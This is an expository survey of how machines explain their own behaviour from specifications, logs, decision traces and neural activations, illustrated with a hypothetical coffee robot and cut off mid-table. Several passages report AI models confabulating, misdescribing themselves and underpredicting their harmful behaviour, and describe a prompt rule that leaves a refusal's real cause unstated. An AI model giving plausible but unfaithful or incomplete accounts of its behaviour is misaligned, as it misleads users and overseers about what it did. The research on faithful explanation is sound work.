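# Machine self-explanation from system records and from learned internals

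## What a machine's self-explanation can be built from

A self-explanation is an account of a system's behaviour and its causes, produced by the system itself or by a component built into it. The system may be a household robot, a car or a software agent that carries out tasks on a computer. Engineers use such accounts to find faults, and users need them to judge how much to rely on a machine. *Explainable Software for Cyber-Physical Systems (ES4CPS)*, a research seminar report (Greenyer, Lochau and Vogel, 2019), also lists insurers, lawyers and auditors among the people who need to understand what a system did.

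The grounding of an explanation is the information that a system builds it from and that people can later check it against. Records, such as design documents and logs, are one kind of grounding, and the numbers inside a trained neural network are another. A language model that answers on a robot's behalf can produce fluent sentences without either. In *What Questions Should Robots Be Able to Answer?*, Wachowiak, Coles and colleagues (2025) collected 1,893 questions that 100 people would ask household robots. They warn that a model without access to the robot's real capabilities, decisions and execution records may confabulate, which means making up specific claims with no support in what happened.

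### A robot that comes back without the coffee

A hypothetical home robot has three main parts. A symbolic planner chooses actions by applying explicit rules to statements such as "the kitchen door is open". A navigation module drives the wheels and keeps a log. A person detector, a neural network trained on photographs, scores each camera image for the presence of a person. The owner sends the robot for coffee. It drives to the kitchen doorway, stops, waits for a minute and returns with nothing, and the owner asks why. A long coat had been hanging on the open door with a hat above it, and the detector had scored the image at 0.90 for "person", although nobody was in the doorway.

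The robot's manual is a specification, which states in prose or a formal language what engineers designed a system to do. One rule in the manual forbids driving within a metre of a person, and another ends an errand after sixty seconds without progress. These rules make the outcome understandable, but they apply to every robot of the same model at all times, so the manual cannot show whether either took effect that morning.

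For that, the owner needs the log, a time-stamped record of events, messages and actions that the system writes while it runs. The log shows that the robot stopped at 10:41:08 on the message "person ahead", timed out at 10:42:08, and got a new destination a second later. This establishes the order of events, but not why the robot went home instead of trying another route. The log also repeats the detector's mistake, because the entry "person ahead" proves only that the detector sent that message. Another source is process state, the values that a running program holds at a given moment, such as its current goal, its plan step or the seconds left before a timeout. Process state would have supplied most of the answer if the owner had asked while the robot was still waiting at the door. An hour later those values are gone, unless some part of the software copied them into the log.

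The choice to go home belongs to the planner's decision trace, a record of the options a decision procedure considered, the rules or scores it applied, and what it chose. Winikoff (2026), in *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, works through a similar errand. (BDI stands for belief, desire and intention, a way of programming agents with explicit beliefs and goals.) The agent can fetch poor free coffee from a kitchen, which takes a staff card, better coffee from the office of a colleague, Ann, if she is in, or good coffee from a shop, for money. Suppose it takes its own staff card and goes to the kitchen. The question "why did you get your own card?" then yields six factors:

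- one goal, to get kitchen coffee;
- three beliefs, that it had its own card, that a staff card was available and that Ann was out;
- two preferences, for its own card over a colleague's and for the kitchen over the shop.

If the questioner asks why it took its own card *instead of* a colleague's, only two factors remain, that it had its own card and that it preferred to use it. The home robot's trace would similarly show that the planner considered a detour through the dining room, found that door shut, and dropped the errand when the time ran out. But the trace takes "person in doorway" as a premise and doesn't record where that premise came from.

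The reason the detector mistook the coat for a person lies in its activations, the numbers a neural network computes internally while processing an input. An investigator who had the activations for 10:41:08 might find patterns that usually accompany a human outline in the part of the image where the coat hung. Researchers can also put activations into words, though *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) cautions that such a description can be highly plausible and still unfaithful. The activations contain nothing about the sixty-second limit or the dining-room door.

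Some engineers divide a robot this way on purpose. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell, 2022) routes all of a robot's information through one component that both decides and explains, and confines neural networks to narrower jobs such as vision. Its example is a rover in a nuclear waste store that drives to waypoint C instead of waypoint B. The rover explains the change by going from its sensor data to its belief that an obstacle lies ahead, then to the rule against collisions and the new plan. The paper suggests that the rover could also show the operator an image of the perceived obstacle. In the coffee case, such an image would have revealed the coat at once. *HEXAR* (2026) keeps the robot's components separate, gives them their own explainers, and uses a selector to choose which explainer handles a given question.

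A vision-language-action model (VLA) removes the division. It is a neural network that turns camera images and a text instruction into robot or vehicle movements. A coffee robot that ran entirely on a VLA would have no planner and so no planner's trace. Its log would hold input images and output movements, with only activations in between.

### Four kinds of claim

A full reply to the owner would mix claims that need quite different evidence.

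| Kind of claim | In the coffee case | Where the evidence lies |
|---|---|---|
| What engineers designed the system to do | "I must stay a metre away from people." | Specification |
| What happened | "I stopped at 10:41 and turned back a minute later." | Log, or saved process state |
| What a network represented | "My detector's activations matched its pattern for a person." | Activations |
| What caused the behaviour | "Without the coat, I would have brought the coffee." | Decision trace for the planner's part; a rerun without the coat for the detector's |

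Errors tend to occur when an explanation moves from one row to the next. The most familiar step is from design to event. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, points out that an agent's configuration can show what it was able to do, but only the record of a run shows what it did. The step from representation to cause is less obvious. A network may contain a pattern for "hat" that has no influence on its person score, so finding the pattern does not establish that it affected the score. Testing for an effect requires an intervention, in which somebody changes one thing, holds the rest fixed and measures how the behaviour changes.

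The questions people ask fall into different parts of the table. In the collection by Wachowiak and colleagues, the largest category, 21.4 per cent, concerned details of how the robot carried out its task, which a log can mostly supply. Another 12.6 per cent concerned the robot's capabilities, which the specification covers. Participants gave the highest importance to questions about how the robot would cope with hypothetical difficulties and how it makes sure that it acts correctly. They ranked the why-questions on which most research concentrates second from the bottom. Hypothetical questions are hard to answer from records alone, because the answer is a causal claim about something that never happened.

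### Faithful, plausible, accurate and auditable

An explanation is faithful when it correctly states what produced the behaviour, and plausible when people find it convincing. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that researchers keep confusing the two. They say human raters can measure only plausibility, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge faithfulness would not need an explanation of it. Nor are explanations shown to be faithful when users perform better with them than without. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn which answers to trust, even though the highlights had no relation to how the model reached them. They worry most about explanations that are plausible but unfaithful, as when a judge relies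 on a convincing but false account of why a program predicted that a defendant would reoffend.

An explanation is accurate when what it states about the world is true, which is separate from whether it is faithful. If the robot stopped because its detector wrongly reported a person in the doorway, "I stopped because my detector reported a person" is faithful, but "A person was standing in the doorway" is inaccurate. An explanation such as "There was no coffee left in the tin" might be accurate and have nothing to do with why the robot turned back.

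Measuring faithfulness is harder than defining it. Suppose an explanation of the detector's output consists of a highlighted region *R* of the image *x*, and let *s* be the score for "person". Two common tests are

- sufficiency = *s*(*x*) − *s*(*x* with only *R* kept), where a low value is good;
- comprehensiveness = *s*(*x*) − *s*(*x* with *R* removed), where a high value is good.

Suppose the explanation highlights the coat. The full image scores 0.90 and the coat alone scores 0.88, so the highlight easily passes the sufficiency test, with a drop of only 0.02. But it fails the comprehensiveness test badly, because the hat still holds the score at 0.85 when the coat is removed, a drop of only 0.05. In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) prove the stronger result that these two tests, and a third that compares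 predicted with observed changes in the score, can each rank a pair of explanations in the opposite order from the others. They argue that "faithful" leaves open exactly what the explanation claims about the model, and they do not conclude that one test is right. In their view, whoever picks a test has to justify that choice for the use at hand. Jacovi and Goldberg had already rejected a yes-or-no standard and called for degrees of faithfulness instead.

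An explanation is auditable when an outsider can trace its claims to evidence and test them without trusting the system. For software agents, Zhao turns this into a checklist to complete before giving a verdict: the policy and its version, the actions and period that the claim covers, the records required and who writes them, and the rule for deciding. The verdict may be that the records support the claim, contradict it, or leave it undecidable because one is missing. For robots, Temel (2026), in *Towards Trustworthy Autonomous Robots*, asks whether an independent engineer can determine which action the robot took, which alternatives it considered and why it preferred the one it chose. In one simulation, a warehouse robot stops for a worker 1.5 metres away. Its trace records a collision risk of 0.70 as the reason, and also records that the robot would have slowed down instead of stopping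 if the worker had been at least two metres away.

Temel reports that 98.1 per cent of 500 simulated decision cycles met this standard. A cycle meets it whenever the log contains an action, some alternatives and a rationale, even if the rationale is false.

An explanation can be auditable but unfaithful. Suppose the robot tells its owner, "I turned back because my battery was down to 18 per cent." The log confirms the reading, but an outsider can also check the planner's rules and find that the low-battery rule applies only below 15 per cent. The explanation was false, and the outsider could discover this because it was auditable. An explanation can also be faithful but not auditable. Suppose the robot correctly reports that the combined outline of the coat and hat pushed the person score over the threshold. If it saved neither the image nor the activations, and the manufacturer has since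 replaced the detector, nobody will ever be able to show that the explanation is faithful.

### The Monitor-Analyse-Build-Explain loop

MAB-EX (Monitor, Analyse, Build, Explain), the best-known general design for getting from records to an answer, came out of the 2019 seminar. *Towards Self-Explainable Cyber-Physical Systems* (Blumreiter, Greenyer and colleagues, 2019) adapts it from an IBM scheme for software that adjusts itself. In the paper's example, a car approaches roadworks on the opposite lane. The road ahead looks free, but a roadside controller tells the car to stop, and the driver wonders why.

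1. *Monitor.* The system collects sensor data, commands and, where useful, earlier exchanges with the user. In the example it needs only the car's position and the controller's response.
2. *Analyse.* It decides whether anything needs explaining, either because the driver has asked or because the behaviour departs from what it has observed before.
3. *Build.* It consults an explanation model, which captures the causal relations between events and the system's reactions, and finds the events that could have led to the stop. The result is still in an internal format.
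4. *Explain.* A second model, of the recipient, determines the wording, the medium and the amount of detail. The driver learns that other cars are coming through the narrow stretch and that a priority vehicle has registered to pass.

Another component updates both models when the system meets behaviour it cannot yet explain. *From Specification Models to Explanation Models* (2022) stresses the split between the third and fourth steps, which allows different explanations for different people. It also notes that engineers can add the whole loop to an existing system.

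Nearly everything depends on the Build step, for which Blumreiter and colleagues sketch two methods. One is a tree with an event such as "vehicle stops" at the root and possible reasons on the branches. Each branch has a prewritten sentence and a condition on the system's variables. If the condition holds, the sentence becomes a candidate explanation. Such trees are easy to add to a finished product, but experts have to write them by hand and can cover only the events they foresaw. A condition can also hold without having caused the event, so a coffee robot might wrongly give its battery as the reason.

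The other method uses executable scenarios, which are small rules about which messages must, may or must not follow others. Each rule has its own explanatory note. Because the scenarios can be run, the system can search back through past states to answer a follow-up question, such as why a priority vehicle is registered, or run them forward to estimate when the car may pass. Engineers can also use the scenarios as the controller's actual program, so that the explanation and the behaviour have a common source. If the scenarios exist only in the explanation layer, somebody has to test whether they agree with the real controller.

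In the coffee robot example, either method would reconstruct the events from "person ahead" to the timeout and the return, but would trace them back to the coat only if the Monitor step also covered the detector's internals.

### How far the field has got

Beyer, Wisy and Tomforde (2026) describe *Self-Explainability in Self-Adaptive and Self-Organising Systems* as the first systematic review of the subject. They found 507 papers in four databases as of April 2025, narrowed these to 154 by title, abstract and keywords, and kept 105 after reading them in full. Only 56 of the 105 defined explainability, explicitly or implicitly. They define self-explainability as "the ability to generate and output explanations of behaviour at runtime". An explanation must give the important features that led to the behaviour, at least one reason for it, and the steps that shaped it. It may come while the system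 acts, shortly afterwards, or in a later forensic analysis.

Of the 105 papers, 24 met that definition. Rankings of which inputs mattered most did not qualify, and neither did logging, since passive recording leaves the user to work out the explanation. By this standard, the coffee robot's log is only material for an explanation. *Towards a Characterization of Explainable Systems* (Bohlender and Köhl, 2019) had already made the same point with a navigation system that directs a car off the motorway because of an accident. The log of traffic messages contains the reason, but in a form that an engineer would understand and the average driver would not.

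Beyer and colleagues also propose six levels. A system at Level 0 explains nothing. At Level 1, an explanation exists and someone can retrieve it at run time, as with a robot that answers only when its owner asks. A Level 2 system recognises for itself that its behaviour needs explaining. Level 3 adds explanations for different audiences, Level 4 adds explanations that adapt to the user or develop in dialogue, and Level 5 covers all past, present, future and hypothetical behaviour. No working system in the review got beyond Level 2, and its summary table lists only five at that level. The designs ranked higher are only concepts. Their ranking is a little uncertain, because the text places MAB-EX alone at Level 4, while the table lists it at Level 3 and gives Level 4 to a different design.

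The search terms centred on words such as "self-explain" and "self-diagnose", so the review will have missed robotics research that uses other names. Only one of the 24 papers falls under its heading for language models. Its finding about evaluation is probably more reliable than its counts. Beyer and colleagues found neither a formal nor an informal standard for judging self-explanations. Authors chose whatever measure seemed to suit their case, and none of the 24 papers tested whether explanations stay stable under small changes. The review's six levels do not fill this gap, because they grade when a system explains itself, to whom and how flexibly, so a robot that invented a new, fluent reason for every listener could reach most of them.

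## Explanations from design documents and formal specifications

An agent that can look up its reasons in a description of its own design has less need to invent them. The idea dates from expert systems, early AI programs that reasoned with hand-written knowledge. Their developers found that a program could explain its tasks and methods if it held an explicit model of them. Ashok Goel's laboratory at the Georgia Institute of Technology has since built several question-answering agents this way. These agents work in education, but researchers have also used the same kind of model in robotics, for navigation and assembly planning.

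### Task-Method-Knowledge models

A Task-Method-Knowledge (TMK) model describes an agent in three parts. A task consists of a goal and its inputs, outputs and subtasks. A method describes how the agent achieves a task, as a series of states with steps between them, and each step points to a subtask or a piece of knowledge. Knowledge covers the information the agent works on and the vocabulary it uses. Methods divide tasks into smaller ones until each is something the agent can do directly. In a TMK model of the coffee robot, the task "fetch coffee" would have the owner's request as its input and a full cup as its output. Its method would run from "at the owner's side" through "in the kitchen" and "cup in hand" and back to "at the owner's side", and its knowledge would include where the kitchen is.

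*Explanation as Question Answering based on a Task Model* (Goel, Sikka and colleagues, 2022) describes AskJill, which uses such a model to answer users' questions inside Skillsync, a web service through which companies ask colleges to train their staff. AskJill's database holds definitions of 41 terms and a hierarchy of 10 tasks, from agreeing on a training plan down to clicking a button. AskJill answers the question "What is an alignment score?" in four steps.

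1. A classifier trained on example questions decides what the user wants: a definition, or the goal, inputs, outputs or subtasks of some task. Here it is a definition.
2. A set of rules picks out the object, "alignment score", and turns the question into a database query.
3. The database returns the stored text.
4. If the system's confidence exceeds a threshold, a dialogue component puts the text into a conversational reply. The user reads that the score represents how well a training plan covers the company's objectives. Otherwise AskJill suggests topics that it can handle.

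The content of the reply therefore comes from whoever wrote the database entry. The paper's sample entries seem to contain a mistake, since the inputs of a training request include a sentence about colleges writing proposals, which is the goal of a different task. None of the four steps would catch such a mistake.

AskJill answered all 1,511 questions in its training set correctly, which is weak evidence because it had learned from them. In a better test, seven users asked it 219 questions while trying out Skillsync in 2021, and it answered 200 (91 per cent) correctly. Of the 19 questions it failed, ten were outside its subject, such as one about the weather, one contained a serious language error, and eight used names for parts of the interface that Skillsync no longer had. However, AskJill could answer only questions about vocabulary or tasks. In earlier focus groups, 15 prospective users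 had raised 52 questions, and only 18 were of these two kinds. Most of the others were about how Skillsync carries out its tasks, the data it uses and what it infers from them.

A language model can widen that range. In *Self-Explanation in Social AI Agents*, Basappa, Tekman and colleagues (2025) added one to SAMI, an assistant that reads students' introductions in large online courses and suggests classmates with similar interests. They built a TMK model by hand from SAMI's code and rewrote its logical statements as short English descriptions. ChatGPT first classifies a question by the part of the TMK model it concerns. A similarity search then finds the descriptions closest to the question. If one of them is a method, ChatGPT goes through its steps in order before it writes the answer. The laboratory also combined a TMK model with ChatGPT in VERA, a system in which learners build and simulate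 models of ecosystems.

SAMI's developers asked it 66 questions, mostly adapted from published collections of questions people ask about AI systems. They judged 49 answers correct, 8 partly correct and 9 wrong. Six of the wrong answers concerned SAMI's outputs, which the self-model did not describe. When asked "What does the output of SAMI mean?", the agent replied that its model did not specify the output. The graders marked this incorrect, although a made-up answer would have been much more harmful. The agent did make something up when asked about its limitations, claiming that it served only students in one of five specialisations. AskJill is less likely to make this kind of error because it retrieves stored text instead of composing new text.

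Basappa and colleagues also removed the self-model in six stages, until ChatGPT had no information about SAMI. Its answers grew less similar to those it gave with the full model, and the change was statistically significant at every stage but one. However, this similarity does not measure correctness. They also concede that ChatGPT could produce satisfactory answers by reasoning alone, so a sensible answer is poor evidence that the agent consulted its design.

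More recently, *A Metacognitive Architecture for Correcting LLM Errors in AI Agents* (Kim, Islam and Goel, 2026) used SAMI's model to find the agent's mistakes. When a student complains, for example, "I don't live in New York," the agent compares the complaint with its task descriptions, identifies the task that extracts facts from students' posts as the source of the error, corrects the stored location and explains what it did. It succeeded at every stage in 15 of 20 constructed cases. Graders gave its explanations full marks in all 20, including the five in which it had misidentified the task or the type of error. The explanation score must therefore measure how well the agent describes the repair, even when the diagnosis is wrong.

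### From a timed automaton to a sentence

TMK models describe a design in ordinary language or simple logic. Engineers of vehicles and other safety-critical machines often also have a formal specification, precise enough for them to prove properties such as the absence of collisions. One common form is the timed automaton. It consists of a finite set of locations, which are the phases a system can be in, and a set of clocks, which all run at the same speed. Each transition between locations can be written as

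(ℓ, *g*, *a*, *R*, ℓ′).

The system may move from location ℓ to location ℓ′ when the guard *g*, a condition on the clocks, is true. It then performs the action *a* and resets the clocks in *R* to zero. A location can have an invariant, a condition that must stay true while the system remains there. Extended versions also let guards and actions use other variables and messages.

*From Specification Models to Explanation Models* applies this to a car that wants to turn at a junction. Its automaton has four locations: far away, crossing ahead, manoeuvre pending and on crossing. Cars broadcast a priority, which starts at zero and rises the longer they wait. In "crossing ahead", a clock *x* has the invariant *x* ≤ *t*, and the transition to "manoeuvre pending" has the guard *x* ≥ *t*. Together these conditions mean that the car moves on after exactly *t* seconds, unless it detects a possible collision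 or hears from a car with at least equal priority first. From "manoeuvre pending" it will enter the junction, unless it receives a priority *p* that satisfies

*p* ≥ *p*₀ + *s*,

where *p*₀ is its own priority and *s* is a fixed margin. An emergency vehicle starts with a priority high enough to do this.

Suppose the car's own priority is 12, the margin is 50, and an ambulance broadcasts 100. Since 100 ≥ 12 + 50, the guard is true and the car aborts its turn. The paper's process for explaining this to a passenger begins long before the journey.

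1. *Extract.* A backward search through the automaton connects every action to the guards and invariants that can lead to it. The result is a tree of actions and possible reasons.
2. *Prepare.* Engineers remove branches that have nothing to do with the topic of the explanation, such as those for counters of started and aborted turns.
3. *Tailor.* They remove whatever this type of user does not notice or need. For a passenger, that includes the car's broadcasts and its internal preparations, so only "start" and "abort" remain.
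4. *Enrich.* They attach phrases to the remaining conditions, drawing on requirements, traffic rules or an expert's knowledge. The inequality becomes "an emergency vehicle has the right of way".

When the car aborts a turn, it finds the branch whose condition is true and can tell the passenger, "I have stopped the turn because an emergency vehicle has the right of way." An engineer's version would keep the variables and show that 100 was at least 12 + 50. The explanation can change further while the car is in use, for example if a passenger asks for more detail. A driving study that the paper cites gives some support for combining an action with its reason. Drivers preferred reasons such as "Obstacle ahead" to descriptions such as "The car is braking", but drove most safely when they received both.

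The method requires the automaton to represent every possible behaviour of the system correctly. Even then, the last step adds the mention of an ambulance, since the specification contains only a number that exceeds another by a margin. If a later version of the protocol also gave buses a high starting priority, the car would still follow its automaton perfectly, but it would tell the passenger it had given way to an ambulance when it had given way to a bus. The paper presents no implementation, so it is unknown how often such mismatches would occur in practice.

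### A design describes every run

The tree of reasons for "abort" lists every way in which a turn can be aborted. Choosing the right branch requires values observed during the journey, which no design document contains. SAMI has the same limit. Its self-model can explain that it pairs students who share hobbies, locations or courses, but Basappa and colleagues say it cannot answer "Why was I matched with student X?" or "How do you know I like books?" A paper on SAMI in *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2025) distinguishes static from episodic questions by how long an answer remains valid. Static questions have the same correct answer until somebody changes the agent. The answers to episodic questions, such as whether a student who had mentioned reading would have got a different match, depend on the data at that moment.

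An agent can mislead users by answering an episodic question with a static fact. One of the 66 test questions was "Why am I matched with a particular student?" A general account of matching would be true and could easily satisfy the student who asked, even if SAMI had misread their post and matched them on a hobby they never mentioned. Kim and colleagues list this kind of misreading among the errors that occurred in ten semesters of use. The remedy is to add run-time records, such as logs, and both the AskJill and SAMI papers propose keeping a trace of each decision.

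### Documents that fall behind the code

Even a general statement about a design is true only of the version it describes. SAMI's developers built its TMK model by hand, which was slow, and Basappa and colleagues warn that someone may have to revise it whenever the code changes. Kim and colleagues report revising it repeatedly across deployments. If they had stopped, the agent would have kept giving clear, consistent answers about an older version of SAMI. Basappa and colleagues asked SAMI ten questions 100 times each and found that the replies hardly varied in meaning, but this test would not reveal an outdated model, which could produce equally consistent replies.

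Extraction from a formal model reduces the manual work. *From Specification Models to Explanation Models* proposes repeating the extraction whenever the system model changes, although the step that adds phrases may still need an expert. It also suggests that the explanation model probably needs an update if the system does something for which the model contains no path. This check would catch missing explanations but not wrong ones, such as an explanation that mentions an ambulance when the vehicle was a bus. Extraction also doesn't show that the running code conforms to the specification, which requires a separate test.

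Language-model products have a different kind of drift, because the model's training ends before its makers finish the product around it. Anthropic's programming agent Claude Code handles this by looking up its own documentation. In *claude_code_docs_map.md*, Willison (2025) describes asking it why a hook, a command meant to run automatically at a certain point, had not triggered. It fetched the current documentation from Anthropic's website, compared it with his settings file and found that he had set up the hook in the wrong format. The product's system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model before any conversation, included an instruction to consult the documentation when users asked about its abilities. Willison wished other products did the same, and found it "infuriating" how badly they answer questions about themselves.

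Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.8 system prompts* (2026) take the simpler approach of putting the facts in the prompt. The November version lists the available products and models. It also describes how Anthropic suspended access to two other models in June 2026, and states that the notice is Claude's only source for this because the suspension happened after its training data ends. For anything else about the products, the prompt warns that "details may have changed" and directs users to Anthropic's website. Both approaches keep the answers as current as the documents, which is usually good enough for questions about products and settings.

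### What a document can establish about a trained network

Questions about behaviour are harder. When engineers write a controller as an automaton and run that automaton, the specification determines what the car does. Developers of a neural network instead describe the behaviour they want, train the network towards it, and then have to find out how far they succeeded. For example, Anthropic uses *Claude’s Constitution*, a long description of the character and values it intends for its models, directly in training. Yet Anthropic warns that Claude's behaviour "might not always reflect the constitution's ideals", so a model that answered questions about itself from this document would be reporting Anthropic's intentions, which may differ from how the model behaves.

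The gap between an assistant's specification and its behaviour can be hard to see because the assistant's own statements may also come from the specification. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), a study of models trained to have a particular character, includes a prompt that tells a language model to write documents about a named assistant. The model must describe the assistant's values and behaviour exactly as the specification does and add nothing. These documents match the specification whether or not the assistant behaves as specified. If an assistant learns from them and later describes itself in the same terms, the agreement does not confirm that either description is accurate.

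In *Self-reported archetypes and behavioral failures in Large Language Models*, Prama, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) compared such descriptions for 22 models. Each model rated itself on 464 pairs of opposite traits, such as obedient and rebellious, and two annotators looked for the same traits in the developers' published documents. The models rated themselves as precise, kind and obedient. Prama and colleagues contrasted these ratings with known failures: inventing facts, flattering users and departing from instructions when acting as agents. The comparison is fairly loose, since a model can be obedient in most conversations and still disobey in some. They conclude that self-ratings are products of the training that shaped the models' behaviour, and should not be treated as neutral measurements of it.

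Blandfort and Pawar (2026) ran a stricter test in *Strangers to Themselves*. They measured how 12 models behaved in nine evaluations, including tests of tool misuse, lying under pressure and giving in to users. In one, they recorded how often a model abandoned a correct answer for each exam subject when a user objected. They then asked for predictions of these rates and calculated the correlation *r* between predicted and measured values, where 1 is a perfect correlation and 0 is none.

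| Who makes the prediction, and from what | Mean *r* |
|---|---|
| The model about itself, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model about itself, from the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model about "capable AI agents in general", from the same questions | 0.28 |
| Other models, each about itself, from the same questions | 0.35 |

A model's account of itself was thus almost useless without the test questions, and with them it was no better than an account of AI agents in general. Self-knowledge could have helped, because in some evaluations the models differed greatly from one another. For harmful behaviours, models predicted rates about 15 percentage points lower when asked about "you" than when asked about a generic agent. The self-reports of three frontier models were not detectably better than those of smaller ones, although the data don't rule out a small improvement.

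Blandfort and Pawar suspect that the models learned a general picture of AI assistants from text about them. The experiments did not give models their own published specifications, so they do not show how well a documentation-based answer would predict behaviour. To help, though, a specification would have to supply knowledge of the particular model that training on a great deal of text about assistants had not, and a document of intentions is not an obvious source of that knowledge.

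Documentation can also restrict what a model says about the causes of its behaviour. The Claude Opus 4.8 prompt tells the model never to use bullet points when it declines a request, and elsewhere tells it not to attribute its behaviour to its system prompt. A user who asks why a refusal came in plain paragraphs may therefore hear about the merits of a softer tone rather than about the instruction. Anthropic's reasons are that users cannot see the prompt and would find such references confusing, and that an appeal to hidden rules would replace the model's actual reasoning. This is reasonable in ordinary conversation, but when the instruction was the cause, the answer omits it, and only a user who looks up the published prompt will find it.

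### Where design grounding works best

Despite these failures, design documents and specifications can be checked before the system runs, whereas logs and activations don't exist until then. Someone can read AskJill's 41 definitions and 10 tasks before any user asks a question, and correct them once for everyone. The passenger's version of the crossing model contains only two actions, so an engineer can check every reason it could produce. *From Specification Models to Explanation Models* expresses the hope that engineers will eventually be able to prove properties of the explanations themselves, as they already do for the controller.

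Design documents are also the natural source for answering questions about purpose. A robot's logs don't show why it keeps a metre away from people, because its designers made that decision, perhaps years earlier. People do ask such questions. In Skillsync's focus groups, questions about tasks were the largest category, making up 16 of the 52 questions. Design documents can also answer questions about what a system can do, as long as engineers wrote the function in question. If SAMI's code contains no step that uses a student's age, SAMI can use its self-model to correctly rule out age as a basis for matching.

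A trained component's purpose does not establish what it can do. The coffee robot's makers can state with authority in its manual that the detector is there to keep people safe, but they have to measure whether it can tell a person from a coat. An entry giving the detector's error rate on images of clothes would help the owner more than one that reads "recognises people".

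## Explanations from run-time logs and decision traces

Only a run-time log can show what a robot's detector reported on a particular errand, though a manual can give the detector's error rate. Many robots already keep such logs to help developers find faults. To answer a user's question from a log, a system has to record events, discard the irrelevant ones, retrieve the entries that bear on the question and put them into words.

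### From a log entry to a sentence

*Interpretability of a Service Robot* (Perera and Veloso, 2018) describes explanations drawn from the run-time logs of CoBots, mobile robots that escort visitors and fetch objects around an office building. The CoBots run on the Robot Operating System (ROS), an open-source framework in which separate programs exchange messages on named channels called topics.

1. *Record.* The logging system saves every message. The CoBots use more than 50 topics at 60 messages a second, which makes over 3,000 messages a second if all topics are equally busy.
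2. *Filter.* For questions about time and distance, only two topics matter: the robot's position and the status of its current task. The system condenses these into one entry per task, with the task's type, details, duration and distance.
3. *Retrieve.* The system turns the question into a query, which consists of an operation and some filters. "How long does it usually take you to escort visitors to the lab?" becomes AVG(quantity = time, task = escort, destination = F3201), the average duration of all escort tasks to room F3201.
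4. *Word the answer.* A template or a language model puts the result into a sentence.

Turning the question into a query is difficult because people can ask for an average with "usually", "typically" and many other words. The CoBots keep a count *C*(*e*, *m*) of how often each expression *e* has had each meaning *m*, and estimate the probability of a meaning as

*P*(*m* | *e*) = *C*(*e*, *m*) / Σ *C*(*e*, *m*′),

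where the sum runs over all recorded meanings of *e*. If "longest" had meant the largest single value nine times and the total once, the robot would choose the largest value, with a probability of 0.9. When it finds no match, it asks the user. Perera and Veloso tested this on 133 questions written by members of the public. The count started empty, and by the end the robot handled about five questions in seven without asking for help or making a mistake.

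Even a correct calculation can mislead. Suppose the coffee robot's log contains three errands, of six, seven and two minutes, and the robot came back with nothing from the two-minute one. If its owner asks how long it usually takes to fetch coffee, the average of all three is five minutes, although the robot has never brought coffee that fast. Perera and Veloso propose "checkable answers", which show the computation behind the result. An owner who could see the three errands would notice at once that the two-minute one should not count.

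### Language models that read logs

Fixed queries cover only the questions that developers foresaw. *Explaining Robot Failures in ROS using Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (Scheltinga and Pek) describes an early ROS explainer, built from if-then rules, that could answer only what the robot was doing and why it had changed its path. Later systems passed the log to a language model, so users could ask any question. A full log is often too long for the model's input, so one of these systems stores it in a database and retrieves the entries that seem relevant to the question. If the search misses a relevant entry, the model answers without it.

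Scheltinga and Pek try to improve the model itself by training it on examples. They recorded 75 simulated navigation runs and paired each with 12 questions and answers. In preliminary results, GPT-3.5 referred more clearly to the log messages after this training. However, GPT-4o wrote the 900 answers, so the training also teaches any mistakes it made in reading the logs.

One of their sample runs shows how this could happen. The robot reached two waypoints but not a third, which lay inside an obstacle on its map. A simplified version of the log records that the robot failed to get a plan, tried its recovery behaviour and gave up, but it contains nothing about an obstacle. If a language model read only these lines and attributed the failure to an obstacle, its explanation would be a correct guess.

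A text log contains only what programmers made the software write. The REFLECT system (Liu, Bahety and Song, 2023) writes its own log from a robot's cameras, microphone and gripper. An object detector finds the objects in each image, and fixed rules work out their spatial relations, such as "inside" or "on top of". A sound model labels noises. The system keeps and captions only the moments when the scene changes, a sound starts or stops, or the robot finishes a subgoal. It also writes a much shorter summary with only the observations at the end of each subgoal.

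GPT-4 then uses the short summary to decide whether the robot achieved each subgoal. At the first failure, it receives all the captions up to that moment and explains what went wrong. If every subgoal succeeded but the task still failed, it looks for a mistake in the plan. In one example, a robot had to boil water, and GPT-4 found that the pot was not on the burner at 00:44. The captions recorded the pot in the gripper at 00:34, the sound "something drops" at 00:36 and an empty gripper at 00:38. GPT-4 concluded that the robot had dropped the pot on the way to the stove.

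Liu and colleagues tested REFLECT on 100 failures in simulated kitchens and 30 with a real robot arm in a toy kitchen. Human evaluators judged whether each explanation was correct and informative. An execution failure occurs when an action goes wrong, and a planning failure occurs when the plan itself is wrong.

| Percentage of explanations judged correct and informative | Simulation, execution | Simulation, planning | Real arm, execution | Real arm, planning |
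|---|---|---|---|---|
| REFLECT | 88.4 | 84.2 | 68.8 | 78.6 |
| Without checking subgoals first | 46.5 | 61.4 | 43.8 | 71.4 |
| With only the end-of-subgoal summary | 76.7 | 71.9 | 56.3 | 71.4 |
| With a language model's own summary of the events | 55.8 | 57.9 | 37.5 | 64.3 |

In the last row, where a language model summarised the events freely, accuracy in simulation fell by about 30 percentage points because the summaries omitted important details. One summary mentioned that the robot had tried to pick up an egg and that its gripper stayed empty, but not that the fridge was closed. REFLECT also did worse on the real arm, where it had to rely on detectors, than in simulation, where it received perfect information about the objects. Liu and colleagues attribute this drop to perception errors, although the tasks were different too.

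A language model also planned a repair for each simulated failure. For execution failures, the repairs succeeded in 79.1 per cent of cases when the planner had REFLECT's explanation and in 41.9 per cent without it. This is stronger evidence than the human ratings, because a repair aimed at the wrong cause will often fail.

REFLECT explains why a task failed, not why the robot acted as it did. The researchers inserted the simulated failures by hand, and a person steered the real arm. "The robot dropped the pot" can therefore correctly describe what happened in the kitchen without explaining why the controller let go.

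### Logs that store causes

REFLECT leaves the language model to infer causes from a sequence of events. A causal log stores them. In the version described by *Personalized causal explanations of a robot's behavior* (2025), which concerns a robot for care homes, each row contains a time, an effect and the conditions that led the program to produce it. For every condition, the row also points to the most recent earlier row in which that condition arose. The coffee robot's causal log might look like this:

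| Row | Time | Effect | Conditions | Earlier row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
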